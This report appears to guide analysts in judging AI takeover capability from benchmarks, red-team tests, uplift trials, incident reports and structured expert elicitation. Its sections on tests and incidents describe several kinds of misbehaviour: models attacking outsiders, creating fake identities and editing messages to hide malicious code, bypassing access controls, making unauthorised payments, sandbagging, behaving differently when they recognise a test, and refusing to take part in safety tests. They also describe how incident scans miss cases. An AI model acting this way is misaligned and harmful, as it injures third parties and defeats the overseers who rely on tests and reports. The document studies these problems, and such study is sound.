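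METR has since built harder tests. It published its update on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks are far longer than any in the old set, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

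### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single one can track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from the scores of models tested on more than one.

In simplified form, the expected score of a model with ability C on a benchmark of difficulty D is:

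score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a describes how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with ability. Suppose a is 1 for two tests, and one model scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. Its ability then equals the hard test's difficulty and is 2 units above the easy test's. A newer model scores 88% on the hard test, which puts its ability 2 units above the older model's. The newer model never took the easy test, but the formula gives it an expected score of 98% on it. A long chain of such overlaps can make models comparable even if they have no test in common.

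The chain of benchmarks needs hard tests at its top end, and adding more saturated ones wouldn't help much. Near 100%, scores barely rise as ability grows, so a one-percentage-point error at 95% shifts the estimated ability about five times as much as the same error at 50%.

Differences on the index are easier to interpret next to scores on a single benchmark. GPT-5 nano (high reasoning effort) and GPT-5 mini (medium effort), two small OpenAI models from August 2025, score 138.8 and 142.0 on Epoch AI's index. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, nano scored 8% and mini 19%. If the leading models gained, say, 15 points a year on the index, the gap of about 3 points between nano and mini would represent roughly two and a half months of progress.

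Trends on the index are less certain than such single values suggest. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times for that finding. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The interval would range from a modest speed-up to well beyond the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

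The scale itself may also mislead. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do. In the formula above, a one-unit increase always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount. But moving from 160 to 170 may not add as much to what a model can do in the world as moving from 130 to 140 did. A threshold that depends on capabilities improving at "double the rate" has the same problem, because the same history could show a larger or smaller acceleration on a different scale.

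### RE-Bench and messy work

METR developed RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and includes five of them in the set it uses to measure time horizons. One task is to repair a damaged language model, and another is to predict good settings for a large training run from small experiments. METR has published all five, which makes them a useful test case for contamination, when a model has seen a test's questions or answers during training.

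On four of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. When METR left out every public task, which made up about 15% of the set, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%.

METR doubts that contamination caused this drop, although it looks that way. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on other optimisation tasks. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. That explanation seems likelier, though the case for it relies partly on Anthropic's word. Private questions offer better protection against contamination, and Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their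 544 questions private.

Even an honest RE-Bench score may not hold outside the test, a problem of external validity. Each task comes with a goal and a numerical measure of progress, while much of a researcher's job is deciding which goal is worth pursuing and how to measure it. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects the difference to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success and works best when a program can check the answer.

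METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than most paid work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. In other domains, time horizons have grown at similar exponential rates, but their lengths differ by orders of magnitude.

How much to discount a high score therefore depends on which part of takeover capability it is used to judge. Hacking is fairly similar to the test tasks, because an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt to enter a system has worked. Long-term planning against opponents who adapt is much less similar, so a good score on tidy software tasks is weak evidence of it.

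### Average score and reliability

A takeover attempt might fail because of one mistake, so a model's consistency can matter as much as its average score. Kelly and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure consistency. They grouped its 544 questions into 136 families of four similar questions and asked each model every question six times. Their strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers.

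An occasional wrong answer lowers the strict measure much more than the average. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its average is 83%, but the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct is 5 in 15, or 33%.

| Model | Single answers correct | Families with all 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
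| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 grows from under 7 percentage points to over 29. Part of that gap comes from refusals, which are failures for a customer but hardly evidence that a model lacks an ability. Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its strict score to 67.4%.

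Multiplying a model's average score by itself underestimates its reliability, because errors cluster in certain questions. For Opus 5.5, 0.912 to the power of 16 is 23%, but Kelly and colleagues measured 63%. Different models often fail the same questions, and in one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. About half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

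This difference matters for takeover because a system could run many copies of a model. When the system needs only one success and can recognise it, as in searching for a security flaw, the model can fail most of the time. If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. Retries don't help when every copy gets a question wrong or when a single failure ruins the plan. If a system must take 100 actions and each has a 99% chance of escaping notice, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. Analysts should therefore decide whether a step in a scenario needs one success or consistent success before they choose a score to represent it.

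The benchmark is limited evidence of everyday reliability. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so error rates on ordinary questions should be lower. Visual mistakes made up 73% of wrong answers, and many dangerous abilities involve no pictures. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they didn't answer the variants or repeat the test, so nobody knows how they would do on the strict measure.

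### Working an extrapolation

Analysts often want to know when a model will reach some required time horizon. If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the calculation is:

months = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

METR first estimated that time horizons double every seven months. By early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, they were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, so a 40-hour requirement is log₂(40 ÷ 3.1), or 3.7, doublings away. That would take 15 months if horizons double every four months and 26 months if they double every seven, which gives a forecast date of August 2027 or July 2028.

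The May figure comes from the old set of tasks. An analyst making a forecast now should replace it with the best 80% horizon in METR's November update and count from the release of the model that reached it. Each doubling of the starting horizon shortens the wait by one doubling time. But one new measurement may not show which rate is right. Six months after May, the best 80% horizon should be about 8.8 hours at the faster rate and 5.6 hours at the slower one. If the new figure could be off by a factor of two, as METR's figures often could, it would be compatible with both rates.

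The required horizon makes a larger difference than any of these choices:

| Required horizon at 80% success | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Months at a four-month doubling | Months at a seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (a working day) | 1.4 | 5 | 10 |
| 40 hours (a week) | 3.7 | 15 | 26 |
| 160 hours (four weeks) | 5.7 | 23 | 40 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 9.3 | 37 | 65 |

If fitting a different curve doubled the current 80% horizon, the largest change METR found for recent models, the projected date would be four months earlier, assuming a four-month doubling time. Requiring a year-long task instead of a week-long one would make it almost 23 months later. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, systematic errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would also move the date by only about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version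 of that analysis.

The required success rate can matter even more. With β at 0.6, as in the Opus 4.6 example, the 99% horizon is 210 times shorter than the 80% horizon, so requiring 99% success would add 7.7 doublings, or 31 months at the faster rate. This is only a rough illustration, since METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

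An analyst can't determine from a benchmark which row of the table applies. That depends on judgments about whether automating AI research takes week-long or year-long projects, how reliably a model must complete them, and how much harder they are than METR's tidy tasks. A forecast that gives a date without stating these judgments omits its most disputable assumptions.

The constant growth rate is also an assumption. *METR Time Horizons* projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that growth is speeding up instead. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, a model would reach 40 hours in about 13 months instead of 15.

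### The case for benchmarks and the case against

Benchmarks take less time to run than trials that involve people. METR's time-horizon evaluation consists of about 1,000 runs, which would take about a day if nothing went wrong but take one or two weeks in practice. Evaluators can then give later models the same tasks under nearly the same conditions. Expert opinion can't be measured repeatedly under such similar conditions, because experts learn, change their minds and hear about one another's views.

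Outsiders can also check the work. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's public data to produce curves that predicted held-out results better, and they didn't dispute the exponential growth. If a trend persists after critics reanalyse the data in several ways, that is good evidence that it is real, at least for the kind of task tested.

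The strongest criticism is that a benchmark can reliably measure the wrong thing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* warns against confusing higher leaderboard rankings with scientific progress, and recommends following the example of psychologists, who built statistical theories of what their tests measured. Both the Epoch index and Nguyen and Fithian's analysis use methods from that tradition. These methods can separate a model's ability from the difficulty of the questions, but they can't measure abilities that no question tests. Neither the 228 software tasks nor the Epoch index measures whether a system could hold power against people trying to take it back.

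Benchmarks also tend to become uninformative when the decision is most urgent, because harder tasks take longer to build and to time. For now, they are much better evidence of how fast AI is improving and which model is ahead than of how close any model is to takeover capability.

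## Reading red-team tests, human trials and incidents

A benchmark averages over many ordinary tasks, while a capability threshold usually concerns a few dangerous ones. Red-team testers try to get the model to do those dangerous tasks. If it breaks into a well-defended network even once without help, it has the ability, however poor its scores elsewhere. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with another prompt, another tool or more time.

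### What twenty failures rule out

Suppose a model makes 20 independent attempts at a task and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

So the testers can rule out success rates above about 14%, but not a rate of 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper bound, and gives 15% here. Lowering the bound to less than 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and to less than 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

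Low success rates matter when someone can try many times. A model with a 1% success rate has an 82% chance of failing all 20 of 20 attempts, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't, because a model's failures cluster in certain tasks. If the 20 attempts were four tries at each of five tasks, and the task alone decided the outcome, the testers would have only five independent observations, and the upper bound would be 45%. The bound also doesn't cover methods that nobody tried, so twenty failures with a poor set of tools don't limit how often the model could succeed with a good one.

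A single success is weak evidence of reliability. One success in 20 attempts is compatible with any true success rate from about 0.1% to 25%. The success also counts only if the model had no hints from people and no access to leaked answers, and if the target was at least as hard as the real one. Simulated tests are better evidence of what a model would attempt than of what it could achieve, because the simulator determines whether an attack works.

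### Why a test can miss an ability

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They wanted to know how often a model would attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Their test had several of the problems that can hide an ability or a tendency.

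One is weak capability elicitation. Claude Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could handle, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that it might have attacked more often in longer runs. Refusals can have a similar effect. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to take part, so the test could not show how they would have done the work they refused. To avoid this problem in tests of ability, Anthropic also uses variants with reduced safety training. In September, such a variant of Claude Opus 5.5 was better than Claude Opus 5 at planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign.

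Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to correct for. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the best controlled measurement, which comes from a game. A red team trained five models, some of which would underperform under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Studying the models' answers failed because the sandbaggers imitated weaker models well. Further training worked much better, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. However, training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in scores didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

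That false alarm hardly matters for estimating capability. If a little training raises a model's score, the higher score is the better estimate of its ability, whatever the reason for the lower one. The red team built in the sandbagging on purpose, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a model that had learned to sandbag by itself. The method also needs a correct demonstration of the task, which testers may not have if no person can do it.

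Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of recognition, which bias results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely than it would in reality and so look more dangerous, while one that realises someone is testing its conduct may look safer because it behaves better than usual.

They measured both from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and every other model in fewer than 10%. Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers said it was at least partly such a test. The question may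 have prompted some of those answers, so the true level of suspicion is probably between the two figures. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

### Trials with people

Uplift trials fall between benchmarks and real events in realism. They need control groups because people judge their own gains badly. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up.

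Two studies from early 2026 show how much results in biology depend on which outcome is measured. In a trial from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The tasks together modelled a procedure for producing viruses, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed the core of that procedure. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) did, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the control group.

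The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

That interval is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. So few people finished the whole procedure that the main comparison was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

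Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a far larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of tasks done on a computer. Novices spent up to 13 hours on the longest problems. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert results. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. This is also an elicitation gap, and it may shrink as people gain practice.

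The most likely reason for the difference between the studies is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing mistakes, which written advice only partly provides. This matters for takeover because an AI system without robots would need people to do its physical work. The 2025 evidence suggests that good instructions were not enough for unskilled people to succeed at difficult physical tasks.

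But trials take months to run and more months to publish. By September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. These are a developer's conclusions from a set of tests rather than a randomised trial, but a null result from the summer of 2025 doesn't refute them, because they concern a much newer model.

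### The July 2026 test

In July 2026, a UK AISI test of how well models could hack also produced evidence about what they would do without being asked. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to retrieve protected data from simulated networks. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, a model took actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

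In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project whose maintainer had no connection with the test. It created fake identities to press for approval and, after someone objected, altered its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The testers had neither told the model to deceive anyone nor told it not to, because they assumed that a model with safety training would not need the instruction.

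The case is mixed evidence of ability. Mythos 5 kept up a deception aimed at real people over a long run, but the attack failed. UK AISI adds that in several cases the attack came close to succeeding and was stopped by alert people rather than by a technical barrier.

The evidence of propensity is stronger, because one unprompted attack on a real person proves that a model will sometimes do this. The frequency is less certain. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Faulty instructions also played a part. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they put the intended solution off limits in some runs, and in 7 of 10 such runs Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route. UK AISI says the faulty instructions don't fully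 explain the behavior, since the model also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

The other five models did nothing comparable, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. Seeing no incidents in nine independent runs would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 28%.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran an experiment on the worst case. They took the model's own summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually state, if asked directly, that an attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of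 25 samples.

This gap between what models say and what they do is a serious problem for anyone who assesses propensity by interviewing a model. It wasn't unique to Mythos 5, since six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than the other models for believing the maintainer was simulated, and that every invalid reason favoured continuing the task. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" but acknowledge that their evidence about its cause is indirect.

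The 100 simulated exercises then tested whether the problem was more general. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the other runs, the main reason for not trying that appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
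| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack seemed unlikely to work, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go through with it. OpenAI's next two models in the table did attack more often. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was wrong or out of bounds, which would be reassuring if the model reasoned the same way outside tests.

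Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and UK AISI's follow-up were published on the same day in October. Both organisations found that newer Claude models behaved much better, but the reason is in dispute. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised the test. The newer models did show much more awareness of being tested, so the fall from 60% to 0.3% can't be taken as a measure of better training, though training may still explain much of it. Tests that the models don't recognise and records of their work for ordinary users would help to settle the question.

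### Incidents outside planned tests

Incident reports avoid one weakness of staged tests, since nobody designed the situation to tempt the model. OpenAI began publishing such reports after its models broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July. It had listed 19 cases by October 16, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model questioned whether it had permission, concluded that the funds in someone else's cryptocurrency wallet were "effectively abandoned", and made an unauthorised payment from the wallet.

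These models acted on real systems, but most of the cases that Forlini and other reporters describe happened while OpenAI was training or testing the models. The cases are evidence of what models do under pressure to finish a task, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

The cases prove that such behaviour occurs, but their number can't be used to estimate how often. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), an employee has to flag a case for the public list, and safety staff then decide whether it is ready to publish or needs investigation. Legal and security obligations can delay the details. The process is voluntary, and no industry-wide standard defines an incident. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by September 26 OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations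 of misaligned activity by its agents. The public list is clearly not a full count, but the notifications don't show how many cases are missing, because one incident can affect several organisations.

Late discovery also distorts trends. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, and OpenAI learned of many of them only months later. If the list shows few cases from the autumn, the models may have improved, new controls may have been working, or nobody may have found the autumn incidents yet.

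For judging takeover capability, the most worrying bias in incident lists is that they include only incidents that left traces. A model that hid its actions well would be missing, and skill at hiding is part of that capability.

A search for incidents can miss some of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan had left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

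The wider search is much better evidence, but its value depends on how reliably it recognises incidents. It found all four known cases. However, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would do the same about 5% of the time, so this result doesn't rule out that the search misses half of them. The four cases were also similar, since all came from tests built by the same outside partner, and other kinds of incident might be harder to spot.

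Dividing incidents by transcripts doesn't produce a useful rate either. Four cases among the 9.2 million reviewed transcripts is one in 2.3 million, while UK AISI saw out-of-bounds actions in one run out of 12. Definitions of an incident differ, but the rates probably differ mainly because most transcripts contain no hard hacking task, no open internet connection and no obstacle that a model could remove by attacking someone. An analyst needs the rate among situations like the one in question, and developers seldom publish how many of those there were.

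Incident counts for different companies mostly reflect which companies publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 24 cases from public sources and considers most of them to have occurred in real use. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, which does not mean that Claude models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. It also notes that many public accounts contain too little information to grade easily. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies what investigators need, including the agent's activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools it was using. With these, an outsider could at least judge whether a model had misunderstood its instructions or ignored them.

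### When to trust this evidence over a benchmark

A clean success should outweigh a low benchmark score for the same ability. If a model has taken over a defended network by itself but does poorly on hacking exercises, either the exercises were badly chosen or the testers failed to elicit its full ability.

A failure should outweigh a high score only under stricter conditions: the testers must have used strong elicitation, made many independent attempts by varied methods, and set a task no harder than the real one. The laboratory trial met part of this standard, so its result is a better guide to what novices could do at a bench in 2025 than any written biology test. How far a failure should lower an estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which here means how many times more probable the failure is if the model lacks the ability than if it has it.

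Even a success can be too narrow to provide much evidence about takeover. Deceiving the maintainer of one software project would take persuasion and some planning, but not the ability to hold power against governments. UK AISI's results also come entirely from hacking exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues make no claim about how far those results apply to other work.

Evidence that a model can do something lasts longer than evidence that it can't. A success remains valid for the model that achieved it unless defenders fix the weakness it used, and later models can usually do at least as much. A failure is out of date once the next model is released, or sooner if someone builds better tools for the old one. If time horizons double every four months, a model that failed a test eight months ago could handle tasks only a quarter as long as today's models can. UK AISI, for example, had judged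 open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it concedes that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

Propensity can change in either direction from one model to the next. In the simulated exercises, the rate fell from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and rose from 0% to 7% and then 32% across three OpenAI models. One model's measured behavior is therefore poor evidence of how its successor will behave, even when the same company trained both.

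## Running a structured expert elicitation

Some questions, such as how a model would fare against a national security agency, can't be answered by tests, however many times they are repeated. Analysts therefore ask experts for their judgment, and a formal procedure makes it harder for the most senior or most confident member of a panel to decide the answer.

M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* against viewing the method as "a low cost alternative to doing the needed science". His paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) covers when and how to use it. Morgan thinks elicitation makes sense only when even the best available research won't tell people enough in time to make a decision. By that rule, a developer that could settle a question with two more weeks of testing should run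 the test instead of polling experts. He also distinguishes topics on which some experts have a basis for prediction from topics on which nobody does, and nobody may have a basis for predicting parts of the takeover question.

### The procedure in order

Suppose a panel has to estimate how many of 40 two-week research projects the best AI model at the end of 2027 will be able to complete.

The analyst first chooses the panel. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that useful estimates require people who know both the risk domain and AI, and that few people do. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends prioritizing knowledge of the subject over training in probability, which a facilitator can partly provide. The panel might include some superforecasters, though the workshop participants doubted that superforecasters' skill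 extends to highly technical questions. Some modellers also use AI models as simulated experts, which is circular when the question is how capable AI models are.

A balanced panel is hard to recruit because the people with the best information mostly work for developers, which profit from releasing models, while many outside specialists entered the field because they were already worried about AI. The analyst can list the main positions and types of employer, recruit from each, and ask everyone to disclose their interests. Panels are usually small. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 studies with panels of between 4 and 21 members.

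The next step is to brief the experts. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise telling them how to answer, why the questions are framed as they are and how the analyst will evaluate the answers. They also recommend practice questions and a dry run with one or two specialists, who then can't serve on the panel. For AI, the briefing should include the relevant test results and the tools, budget and number of attempts used to get each one.

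Each expert then privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and finally a best guess. People who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it and give too narrow a range. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) collected the same three values for each type of food, and the facilitator told the experts that the best guess didn't have to be in the middle of the range.

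Some facilitators also ask how confident the expert is that the range contains the truth, and then stretch all the ranges to the same confidence level. If an expert answers 8 to 20 projects, with a best guess of 12 and 60% confidence, a 90% range would extend 90/60, or 1.5, times as far from the best guess on each side, running from 6 to 24.

Very small probabilities need extra care. Hanea and Nane note that experts may give 0% as the low end for a rare event, which amounts to calling it impossible. Asking "in how many cases out of 10,000?" sometimes helps.

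In the discussion, the facilitator shows everyone's answers without names and asks for the reasoning behind the highest and lowest. Some disagreements arise because experts interpreted the question differently. For example, one may have assumed that people could give the model hints. The aim is to share reasons and clear up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree. Discussion doesn't necessarily make people overconfident. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to bays in New Zealand, found that it left experts more uncertain.

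Finally, the experts answer again in private, so they can change their minds without embarrassment, and the analyst combines their second answers.

### Four protocols

The best-known protocols arrange these steps differently.

| Protocol | How it works | What it guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds | Deference to senior or forceful colleagues | People may drift towards the middle without a new reason |
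| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Experts answer privately, discuss, and answer privately again, and the analyst averages the results | Misread questions and forced agreement | An equal average gives poor judges as much say as good ones |
| Sheffield method (SHELF) | Experts answer privately, then agree with a facilitator on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them | A mechanical average that ignores the experts' reasons | A dominant member or a weak facilitator can steer the result |
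| Cooke's classical model | The analyst scores experts on questions with known answers and weights them by their scores | Confident experts whose ranges are usually wrong | It needs good test questions |

In their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues follow the IDEA protocol, which they describe as a modified Delphi. According to *Review of SEE guidelines*, the European Food Safety Authority's guidance covers the other three protocols, with its own version of Delphi. There is little evidence for preferring one protocol to another. *Reference Case Methods* found that recommendations on almost every choice an analyst makes have little empirical support. An analyst can also combine protocols, for instance by running IDEA's two rounds and then applying Cooke's weights.

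### Cooke's model in full

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, designed his model to weight experts by their performance. Alongside the questions of interest, experts answer N seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, they give three values. They think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third.

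These points divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of true values will fall into the lowest bin, 45% into each of the middle two and 5% into the highest. The analyst compares these expected shares, p, with the observed shares, s, using a measure called relative information:

I(s, p) = Σ s × ln(s/p), summed over the four bins

It is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is then:

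C = P(χ² ≥ 2N × I(s, p)), with 3 degrees of freedom

This is the tail probability of a chi-square distribution, a standard curve for judging whether counts differ from expectation by more than luck would explain. C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. With N = 10, the calculation for two experts is:

| Bin | Expected share | Expert A's share | s × ln(s/p) | Expert B's share | s × ln(s/p) |
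|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% point | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.4 | 0.832 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.047 | 0.1 | −0.150 |
| 50% to 95% | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.047 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% point | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| I(s, p) | | | 0.044 | | 1.057 |
| 2N × I(s, p) | | | 0.89 | | 21.1 |
| Calibration score | | | 0.83 | | 0.0001 |

Seven of the ten true values fell outside Expert B's 90% ranges, when about one should have. Expert A's 0.83 is the highest score possible with ten questions. A perfect score of 1 takes at least 20, because with ten the expected number of true values in each bin isn't a whole number.

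An expert could score well on calibration with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also rewards informativeness. For each question, the analyst takes the range from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, including the true value if it is known, and extends it by 10% at each end. The information score is:

Information = Σ p × ln(p/r), summed over the four bins

The term r is the share of that overall range each of the expert's bins covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. In this example, halving the width of the expert's range roughly doubles the score. The analyst averages the scores over all the questions.

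An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Suppose Expert A has an information score of 0.55 and Expert B has 1.14. Multiplying these by their calibration scores gives 0.46 and 0.0001, so Expert A gets over 99.9% of the weight even without a cutoff. Information scores vary much less than calibration scores, so they mainly affect the relative weights of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

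The analyst usually tries each possible cutoff and keeps the one that gives the combined panel the best score, treating the panel as if it were one more expert. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits this idea to Simon French. He adds that some practitioners set the cutoff low enough for every expert to keep some weight, which doesn't quite fit the theory but has worked well in practice.

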